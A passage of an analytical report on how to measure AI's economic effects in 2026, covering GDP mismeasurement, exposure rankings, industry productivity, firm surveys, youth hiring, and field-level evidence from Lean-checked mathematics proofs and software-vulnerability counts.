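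### Earlier claims that GDP was missing growth

Economists had a similar argument when US productivity growth slowed in the 2000s and some suspected that GDP was missing the value of the internet. Korinek and McKelvey report that two studies, one by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf in 2016 and one by Syverson in 2017, concluded that the measurement errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that they did not match the pattern of slowdowns across countries.

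A large error in measuring one product can have little effect on the total. The economist Jerry Hausman calculated that the US price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones. If telecommunications made up 2% of GDP, this error would hide less than 0.05 percentage points of annual growth.

If statisticians overstate price growth by 10 percentage points a year for products that make up 2.5% of GDP, they miss 0.25 percentage points of GDP growth each year. That is enough to matter over a decade but far too little to hide a broad transition. Nordhaus's 2015 paper on the economic singularity gave 10% of 2.5% as 0.025 percentage points instead of 0.25, a misplaced decimal point that can make such errors look smaller than they are.

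Korinek and McKelvey accept the conclusion about the past but doubt it will hold for AI. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so people's time and attention limited their benefits. AI may eventually replace human labour, which would remove that limit. Once AI competes directly with workers, its price may also stop falling so quickly, because buyers will compare it with wages rather than last year's model. Growth that official figures had missed could then appear in them suddenly.

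This is a good reason to improve the statistics now, but we can infer little from it about 2025 or 2026. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that current errors are large enough to change headline figures materially. Citing their 4 points as an estimate of missing growth goes well beyond what they argue.

### A corrected figure for 2025

Official productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector was 2.3% in 2025. The middle row of the table adds at most 0.5 points to GDP growth. If the price indexes for final products miss half of that, and uncounted spending on reorganisation rose by 0.3% of GDP, the two corrections total 0.55 points of GDP. That is about 0.7 points for the smaller nonfarm business sector, so its corrected productivity growth would be roughly 3%.

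With Haskel's deflator and no hidden reorganisation, the corrected rate is at most 2.5%. It reaches 5%, the rate used to represent a broad transition in the regime-switching test, only if the correction includes the full 1.1 points from Korinek and McKelvey's deflator and a full point for reorganisation. That would require final price indexes to miss all of AI's improvement and companies that barely use AI to reorganise on an enormous scale.

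Even 3% is not directly comparable with the official 1.5% for 2007–19. Smartphones and free online services spread during those years, and the accounts missed some of their value too. Correcting only the recent figure would exaggerate the acceleration.

The official figures also capture more of the new technology than critics sometimes suggest. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) attributes half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research. Generative AI was not in wide use for most of that period, so this is evidence about software in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the accounts miss digital progress.

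### Better accounts

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for compiling GDP, classifies AI as a distinct type of software and recommends counting data as an asset. Separate figures for AI would solve part of the classification problem. They would do less to capture improvements in quality, because the standard recommends valuing data at production cost, and a dataset can become far more useful at no extra cost. Change will probably also be slow, since the last comparable reform, counting research and development as investment, took decades from proposal to implementation.

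A satellite account is quicker because it regroups existing figures without changing GDP. The BEA already has one for the digital economy, which made up 10% of GDP in 2022. For AI, Highfill and colleagues suggest choosing the relevant products, estimating how much of each is AI, and then tracing the industries and workers that produced it. Estimating the AI share is the hardest step. For this, they consider company accounts, private market data, occupational statistics and a survey in which 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research in 2019. In a later summary, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026), they estimate that new government surveys would take many years.

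The BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised in June to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. Britain's Office for National Statistics is compiling its own account, described in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. The American figures will cover AI production, so they could confirm or correct Korinek and McKelvey's $250 billion estimate, but they would not measure how much AI's customers gained from it.

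Brookings proposes an index of AI use that draws on developers' records of how many tokens each industry and region consumes. It could track use almost in real time, and it would measure how heavily businesses use AI, which most surveys don't. But tokens are a poor unit. If answers keep getting 2.2 times longer each year, the index would more than double annually even if people asked no more questions than before.

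Coyle and Poquiz would start by measuring companies' purchases of AI services, which statistical agencies do not currently record. They also want surveys of how workers divide their time between tasks, since a job can keep its title while AI takes over much of the work. They illustrate the problem with the industrial revolution. If Britain had kept modern accounts, they would have shown rising purchases of steam engines and rising output of cotton, but not the new factory system that connected them. Somebody would have had to count the factories and the textile workers in the towns to see that system.

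## Watching the industries, firms and workers where effects should come first

To find a change before it reaches national totals, analysts can rank industries and occupations by how much of their work AI could do, then check whether those at the top have departed from their past trends. In late 2026, the two candidates for such a change in the United States are unusually fast growth in the information sector and weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but neither has clearly spread further.

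### Ranking work by exposure

Most rankings start from O*NET, an official US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In the ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. The task counts fully if a chatbot alone would be enough, and half if it would also need extra software. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, three that a chatbot could speed up and four that need extra software. Its exposure is:

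(3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.5

An industry's exposure is the average across its occupations, weighted by the number of workers in each. If 60% of an industry's staff have jobs that score 0.6 and the rest have jobs that score 0.1, the industry scores 0.4.

Office work ranks highest for exposure to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*, reports that accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed in a French ranking. For the United States, Soto and colleagues put information, finance, and professional and business services in their high-exposure group. They place manufacturing, wholesale, retail, education and health in the middle, and construction, utilities, transport and hospitality at the bottom.

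These ratings describe what AI could do, but analysts can also use logs of what people actually do with it. Anthropic publishes estimates of how many conversations with its Claude models concern each task, and of whether users hand the task over or work through it with the AI. These logs cover only one company's customers, and they are affected by the same employment changes an analyst wants to explain. If employers cut junior staff and give the work to Claude, the occupation will look more exposed because of the cuts. Older task ratings avoid this problem, but they are based on the chatbots of their time and may underrate the exposure of jobs that the agents of late 2026 can do.

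It is therefore safer to fix the ranking in advance using task ratings and use the logs as a check, though the choice may matter less than expected. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) repeated their study of young American workers with five other exposure measures, and with each one, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10–13%.

### Choosing a baseline

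The choice of baseline matters more, because exposed industries already differed from others before ChatGPT. One example is the information sector, the subject of the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. The sector's real output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy.

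That is a lead of 11.5 percentage points, but the sector usually leads. From 2010 to 2026 its output per worker grew by an average of 7.7% a year, against 1.2% for the economy. Subtracting the usual lead leaves:

(13.7 − 2.2) − (7.7 − 1.2) = 5 points

The old lead therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent AI effect. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the lead would have continued without AI. If the sector makes up about 5% of GDP, the extra 5 points would add about a quarter of a point to national growth.

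Even those 5 points may have little to do with people using AI at work. A data centre produces a lot of output with very few employees, so building more of them raises the sector's output per worker even if no programmer or editor becomes more productive. The St. Louis Fed says only that early AI-driven gains seem possible, and one year of data can support little more than that.

Detailed accounts that separate out capital's contribution would help, but they are published late. The industry accounts that the BEA (2026) updated in April end in 2024. An analyst has to use the quarterly figures first and check them against the full accounts a year or two later.

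### Which industries account for the gains

In a February 2026 bulletin for the Kansas City Fed, Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller compared industries' contributions to US labour productivity growth in 2010–19 with those from late 2022 to mid-2025. They added up the contributions from lowest to highest. In the later period, the total did not rise above zero until they had included industries making up 64% of the economy, so the other 36% accounted for the entire net gain.

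Growth was more concentrated than in the 2010s but also about twice as fast, at 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%. The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional services and real estate, which had also led before the pandemic. Within professional services, much of the gain came from computer systems design, where one would expect AI to help early. The gains in retail and real estate are harder to attribute to AI.

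Melek and Miller also compared productivity growth with the share of firms in each industry that use AI. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, and differences in AI use accounted for 19% of the variation between industries. But this comparison doesn't account for earlier growth, so the information sector's usual lead is counted as an effect of AI. AI use accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though a smaller share of manufacturing firms use AI. This second comparison is better because it measures change from a baseline, but it is still imperfect because contributions also depend on an industry's size.

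Soto and colleagues find much the same with their three exposure groups. Productivity has grown faster in the high-exposure industries, but the trend in each group has been fairly consistent. They suggest that a widening gap could be an early sign of AI's effect. The information sector's strong year might be the start of such a widening, which Melek and Miller's data would not show because they end just as that year begins.

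### What executives report

Another approach is to ask executives about their own firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms between November 2025 and January 2026, apparently in the same four-country programme that Hazan described. The researchers asked everyone the same questions and worked with central banks to get more executives to answer.

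In this survey 69% of firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and reduce employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75 points a year, which would be a respectable technology boom but far short of a broad transition.

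Other surveys find a little more. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees between February and April (Genre and Parpais, 2026). About 67% used generative AI, and 31% of those, or 21% of all the firms, had already seen productivity gains. In the United States, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found adoption to be "widespread but shallow", and the measured gains were smaller than those executives perceived.

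Baslandze and colleagues found that the gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. That would explain why so few firms report job losses. Net effects on employment were small, though larger firms made bigger cuts and companies were shifting from routine clerical work towards skilled technical jobs. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* found that almost 90% of firms in Canada that had adopted AI reported no change in employment.

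Executives can misjudge their own companies, but it would be strange for nine in ten to overlook a transformation. A better reason for caution is that Yotzov and colleagues finished their survey in January 2026, when the best agents could complete very few of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The answers are therefore good evidence about the effects of chatbots, but poor evidence about the effects of the agents that companies could buy by November.

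### Why adoption figures disagree

Published estimates of AI adoption range from about a fifth of firms to more than two-thirds. The three American figures in this table come from *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

| Source | What it counts | Share using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Census Bureau | All firms, large or small | About 20% |
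| US household survey | Employed people who use AI at work | Over 40% |
| Ramp, an expense-management company | Its business customers that pay for AI | Over 50% |
| Genre and Parpais | French firms with at least 20 employees | 67% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | 69% |

Much of the disagreement between surveys of AI use comes from how they account for firm size. In an economy of 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each, if 12 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, then 20% of firms use it, but those firms employ 70% of the workers. SIEPR cites Federal Reserve research that found the surveys agree much more closely when each is weighted by employment.

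Wording and sampling explain some of the rest. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's survey asked whether firms used AI to produce goods and services, which excludes a lot of office work. The survey now asks about any use. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology companies. The Census survey is the best of these for tracking change over time because it is nationally representative and comes out every two weeks, but its figures from before and after the new question are not comparable.

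None of these figures is much use for estimating AI's effect, because a firm counts as an adopter whether its staff use AI for ten minutes a week or all day. Hours of use matter more:

working time saved = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours spent using it × time saved per hour of use

Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Suppose 40% of workers use it that much in a 40-hour week, and each hour of use saves half an hour. AI would then save 0.75% of the economy's working time. If every worker used it for 1.5 hours a week, the saving would still be below 2%. But if the original 40% used it for ten hours a week, the saving would be 5%. A rise in adoption from 40% to 100% would be widely reported, but it would save less time than this heavier use by people who already have AI.

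### AI spending relative to payroll

Hours of use have a flaw of their own, which is growing. An agent can work all day after someone has spent five minutes giving it instructions. The company still has to pay for that work, though, so an analyst could instead track how much firms spend on AI relative to what they spend on people:

AI spending ratio = spending on AI subscriptions, usage fees and computing ÷ wages and benefits

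Any measure of what firms spend on AI has to include usage fees, because most adopters rent their AI from other companies and invest little themselves, as Baslandze and colleagues found.

The ratio of employers' spending on AI to their spending on workers is probably still very low. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that US data centres supplied AI services worth $164 billion in 2025. Labour receives roughly half of a GDP of about $31 trillion, so even if American employers had bought all of those services, they would have spent only about 1% as much on AI as on workers. They bought less than that, since the estimate includes services to consumers and foreign customers.

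AI can be doing a lot of work even when the ratio of AI spending to payroll is low. If AI costs a tenth as much as a person for the same task, AI spending equal to 1% of payroll buys as much work as 10% of the staff would do. Falling prices can keep the ratio flat while the amount of work AI does grows quickly, so analysts should record AI prices alongside the ratio.

A high ratio does not prove that the spending achieves anything, either. Suppose a company with sales of $20 million and a payroll of $10 million raises its AI spending from $50,000 to $1 million, or from 0.5% to 10% of payroll. If sales then reach $24 million with the same payroll, each dollar of wages supports 20% more sales, and AI may well be the reason. If sales stay at $20 million, the company has only added a cost. Rises in both the ratio and real output per worker, at many firms that were not already growing unusually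 fast, would indicate a transition.

So far, the firms that spend the most on AI are not shrinking. SIEPR cites a study by Ramp's economists in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI, with the growth driven by those that spent the most on it per employee. This probably reflects which firms buy AI as much as what AI does, because fast-growing companies have more money to spend on new tools. Few companies publish the figures needed for the ratio, so the best data come from payment companies whose customers are not typical. Adding a question to the Census survey would greatly improve the data.

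### Young workers

A company that gives some of its entry-level work to AI can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. Young people depend most on new openings, so they should be among the first affected.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this in records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample is a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, which they followed from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure and measured the change in employment since November 2022. Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with keeping pace, the exposed group fell short by:

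1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. It comes from less hiring, since young people also left exposed jobs at a lower rate. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has barely responded.

This is a large effect on a small group. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the missing jobs amount to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Overall employment still grew by 6%.

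Other factors could also explain the fall in hiring around 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March of that year, and SIEPR cites two papers which found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after that but before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work may also have made juniors less attractive to employers, because they are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several of these explanations.

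| Adjustment | Employment of 22–25-year-olds, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
| --- | --- |
| None | −18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% |
| Remote work | −15% |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9% |
| All three | −8% |

Adjusting for interest rates makes no difference here, and leaving out technology firms and computer occupations changes little. Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the estimated effect, and with all three adjustments the result is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But adjusting for education may remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure, because AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range.

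Overhiring explains part of the longer trend. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level. Neither overhiring nor interest rates would lead us to expect this further decline, which continued into 2026, well after interest rates had peaked.

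The evidence most specific to AI comes from the Claude logs. Employment of young people fell most in jobs where users tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and the decline was smaller among older workers. There was no similar decline in jobs where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

The biggest weakness of the ADP evidence is that national data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap among the youngest workers was 13% in the ADP sample but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring at some large American employers, but nobody yet knows how much it has affected such hiring nationwide.

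France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Terminations fell too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Remote work could also explain the French result, as it could the American one. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that the jobs easiest to automate are often those that people can do from home.

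Canada does not fit this pattern. Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for people aged 15–29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. In coding-intensive jobs the rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so most of the decline came before ChatGPT's release.

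Tariffs and swings in immigration also disrupted the Canadian job market, and if they hit jobs with low exposure to AI hardest, they could be hiding an effect of AI. The Bank of Canada used a different measure and found one sign of trouble. Unemployed people from highly exposed occupations have become less likely to find work, relative to those from less exposed ones. The three countries have the same AI models but different results, which suggests that local conditions still matter at least as much as AI.

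Layoff announcements are a much worse guide to AI's effects than hiring is. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) notes that employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons. SIEPR adds that some employers are laying off workers to free up cash to invest in AI. Those layoffs are an effect of the AI boom, but not of AI doing the workers' jobs.

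### Are most people really unaffected?

Public surveys can test whether a transition is hidden, meaning that most people have not experienced it. Over 40% of employed Americans use AI at work, so most office workers now have some contact with the technology. In a 2025 survey cited by DG Trésor, 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

Evidence that AI has changed workers' lives is much harder to find. A large Danish study described by SIEPR linked workers' use of AI to data on their jobs and found that AI had changed how they divided their time between tasks, but not their employment, hours or earnings. In the United States, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Unemployment among recent graduates has risen more, by 1.6 points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026, though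 AI may be only part of the reason.

The premise that most people do not experience the transition holds for jobs and pay, but not for contact with AI. Future surveys should ask whether AI has changed a person's pay, hours or main tasks, because nearly everyone will soon say yes if asked whether they use it.

### Spreading or staying confined

AI's effects should spread roughly from the most exposed work to the least, reaching accountants before construction workers. A rise everywhere at once would suggest another cause, such as a recovery in demand.

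| Measure | Effects are spreading | Effects are staying confined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity by industry | Finance and professional services exceed their usual lead for two years or more, then medium-exposure industries speed up | Only the information sector and computer services exceed their earlier trends |
| Concentration of gains | Well over 36% of the economy accounts for the net gain | The share stays near 36% or shrinks |
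| Use of AI | Weekly hours rise in most occupations, at small firms as well as large ones | A few occupations account for most of the hours |
| AI spending relative to payroll | The ratio rises at the typical firm, along with output per worker | The ratio rises only at a small group of heavy spenders |
| Employment | The gap appears in national surveys and among workers over 25 | The gap stays among the youngest workers at large firms |

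The last row already shows a hint of spreading, though most of the other readings still look confined. Among firms that ADP has covered since 2021, employment of workers aged 26–30 in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 7% relative to the least exposed fifth. In the smaller set of firms with records back to 2018, the gap is 5% and could be due to chance.

We would expect that in a concentrated transition, but also in an ordinary boom. The information sector's 13.7% growth is less than twice its average, which makes it a good year but hardly a break with history. Several years of 20% or 30% growth that came from more than new data centres would be much harder to explain as a normal boom.

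Effects that stay confined for years could also spread abruptly. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which people and AI agents form competing firms. In the model, employment changes gradually when AI replaces some workers inside existing companies, but suddenly when AI agents can coordinate with each other well enough for firms made up mostly of AI to outcompete firms made up of people. The model is theoretical, not a forecast, but it implies that averages across existing firms could show little change until shortly before those firms lost their customers. Analysts should therefore also track the market share of the companies with the highest AI spending relative to payroll, including new ones with hardly any employees to survey.

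## Measuring change within a single field, with mathematics and software security as examples

To track change in a field such as pure mathematics, an analyst has to measure what the field itself produces. Such a field sells almost nothing and employs few people, so industry output and payrolls are little help. In late 2026, discoveries in mathematics and software security are coming much faster than they used to, but the effects on people outside those fields have grown much less.

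### Judging a field by its own output

A good measure tracks an output that outsiders can check and compares its current rate with the rate before AI. The analyst then has to distinguish a rise in important results from a rise in the total number, and find out whether anyone uses the results.

Elliptic curves, which are cubic equations in two unknowns, provide a small example. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite set. Curves of high rank are very hard to find but easy to check. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives an equation and 32 solutions, which anyone with suitable software can test.

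The record rank for an elliptic curve rose only from 28 to 29 between 2006 and 2024. In September 2026, Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reported that Claude had beaten the record in days, and by November it had reached 32. It had risen by three in about three months, after rising by one in 18 years. But the AI-assisted searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), and nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper limit. The record is therefore good evidence that searching has become faster, but poor evidence of new ideas. So far, the people who use these results are other number theorists.

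### What a computer-checked proof establishes

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

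"Checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends four questions:

1. Does the code state the theorem that people think it states?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Do independent checking programs accept the proof?

The first question can be hard to answer. One short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

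The Riemann proof passes all four tests. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers certified it within about a day. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checking programs written in different languages accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists separate checks of all 175,187 modules.

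The proof is correct, but mathematicians cannot yet learn much from it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. By contrast, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have already worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". The weaker result may well have influenced more research so far.

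The newest large result shows why the first question matters. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also argues in the papers that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the proof Lean accepted does not cover that claim, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains.

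### From 722 manuscripts to a count of results

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

The count of 722 manuscripts is a poor measure of progress because many problems have more than one manuscript. The count of 372 problems is better, but it needs to be compared with the number of problems the model was given. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is extraordinary for unsolved problems, but a model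 with this rate is very different from one that solves whatever mathematicians give it.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and Xena has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. The three withdrawn manuscripts were among the roughly 400 without code. Their errors came to light within a day, too soon for anyone to have read all 400 carefully, so the true number of errors could be much higher.

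Counts of papers are an even worse measure. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where researchers in mathematics, physics and computing post papers before publication, roughly doubled in the two years to September 2026, when they reached 40,363. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and from October 1 the server limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose by 4% in October, to a record 42,152, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These totals cover every subject on the server, and the number of papers can double without any increase in knowledge.

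The mathematician Daniel Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, describes a similar surge in combinatorics and doubts that anyone reads much of it. Three groups proved Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously, and OpenAI and Anthropic have replicated each other's discoveries, so an analyst who added up the announcements would count some results two or three times. Litt thinks papers and proofs are now "mispriced", since universities reward them as signs of expertise that an author may no longer need.

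A better measure is the time needed to repeat one fixed task. In early September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. On November 9, its researchers announced that they could do it in 30 hours, about nine times faster, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Kevin Buzzard, an expert in this kind of work at Imperial College London, compiled the September code before vouching for it, but the 30-hour figure is the company's own. Independent checking matters because a Meta paper in May announced Lean versions of 26 textbooks that turned out to be full of errors.

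Mathematics therefore meets the first requirement for a concentrated transition, a clear break with past rates. How this change would affect the rest of the world is much less clear.

### Why almost none of this reaches GDP

Mathematical proofs are not sold, and national accounts generally value the output of public and non-profit universities at what it costs to produce. If a mathematics department proves ten times as many theorems with the same staff and budget, its measured output stays the same. The computing that OpenAI used for its manuscripts is mostly a business cost, so national accounts do not count it separately.

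A generous guess at the field's size gives a similar result. If the United States had 50,000 research mathematicians who each cost $150,000 a year, they would cost $7.5 billion in total, or about 0.02% of GDP. Even if statisticians counted theorems in GDP and the number of theorems doubled, GDP would rise by 0.02% at most.

Daily life has changed just as little. Programmers who needed the Riemann hypothesis could already act as if it were true, so the proof mainly removes a doubt. Better mathematics could eventually improve engineering or encryption, but an analyst should wait for a particular product or method that uses a new theorem before counting such a benefit. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians who advise the company and call its manuscripts "the beginning, not the completion".

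### Software flaws, found and exploited

Security researchers register software flaws in a public catalogue called CVE. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) also gives a second tracker's count, which was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. These totals understate the change because the 2026 count covers only part of the year. The second tracker's daily average rose from 132 entries in 2025 to 308 in 2026, or 2.3 times.

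VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic, which runs the best-known programme, with only 442 entries, about 0.5% of the total. The rest of the surge came from many researchers and firms searching code with AI tools, which no single developer's announcements would have shown.

VulnCheck also finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws. Because the total number of flaws is growing, that steady share implies more exploited flaws, with about 1,400 among the first 100,000 flaws of 2026, against roughly 670 for 2025. Google's researchers use a much narrower count. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025.

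| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws recorded per day | 132 | 308 | 2.3 times |
| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.6 | 17.6 | 1.7 times |
| Public exploits and write-ups reviewed by VulnCheck per month | About 1,700 | About 2,400 | 1.4 times |

The middle row probably understates the rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit the flaws disclosed in 2026. The last row probably overstates it. Its source, *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), warns that fake AI-written exploits are now common, and that the usual reason to reject a GitHub page offering an exploit is that it contains no exploit code.

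The evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is mixed. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Google's researchers have since found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and then attack unpatched systems. Publishing a patch can therefore increase the danger for anyone slow to install it.

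Many of the software flaws that AI has found don't have fixes yet. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed, or about 4%, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some reports are recent, and the ledger may be missing some fixes, but flaws are plainly being found faster than they are fixed. Measuring security by the number of flaws found would therefore overstate the improvement, because users are safer only once they have installed the fixes.

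### How two PHP flaws reached the public

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to strike before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

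The public noticed a precaution rather than an attack, and it came from two flaws among about 100,000. The total number of flaws does not help analysts anticipate such an event. A thousand flaws that each affect one website in 100,000 together expose at most 1% of websites, whereas a single flaw in PHP could expose most of the web. Analysts should therefore weight flaws by how many people depend on the software. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives similar advice to security teams, who need to know whether attackers are using a flaw and which of their own systems it affects.

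Changes in security therefore reach the public much more directly than changes in mathematics do, though measured outcomes in security have changed less. A doubling of exploited flaws is serious, but it is not on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### Is mathematics an early sign for other fields?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. Developers can score each attempt in AI research, as they can in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

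The argument for a wider effect is that training methods transfer. Patel (2026) points out in a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that these models then proved useful in many other kinds of work.

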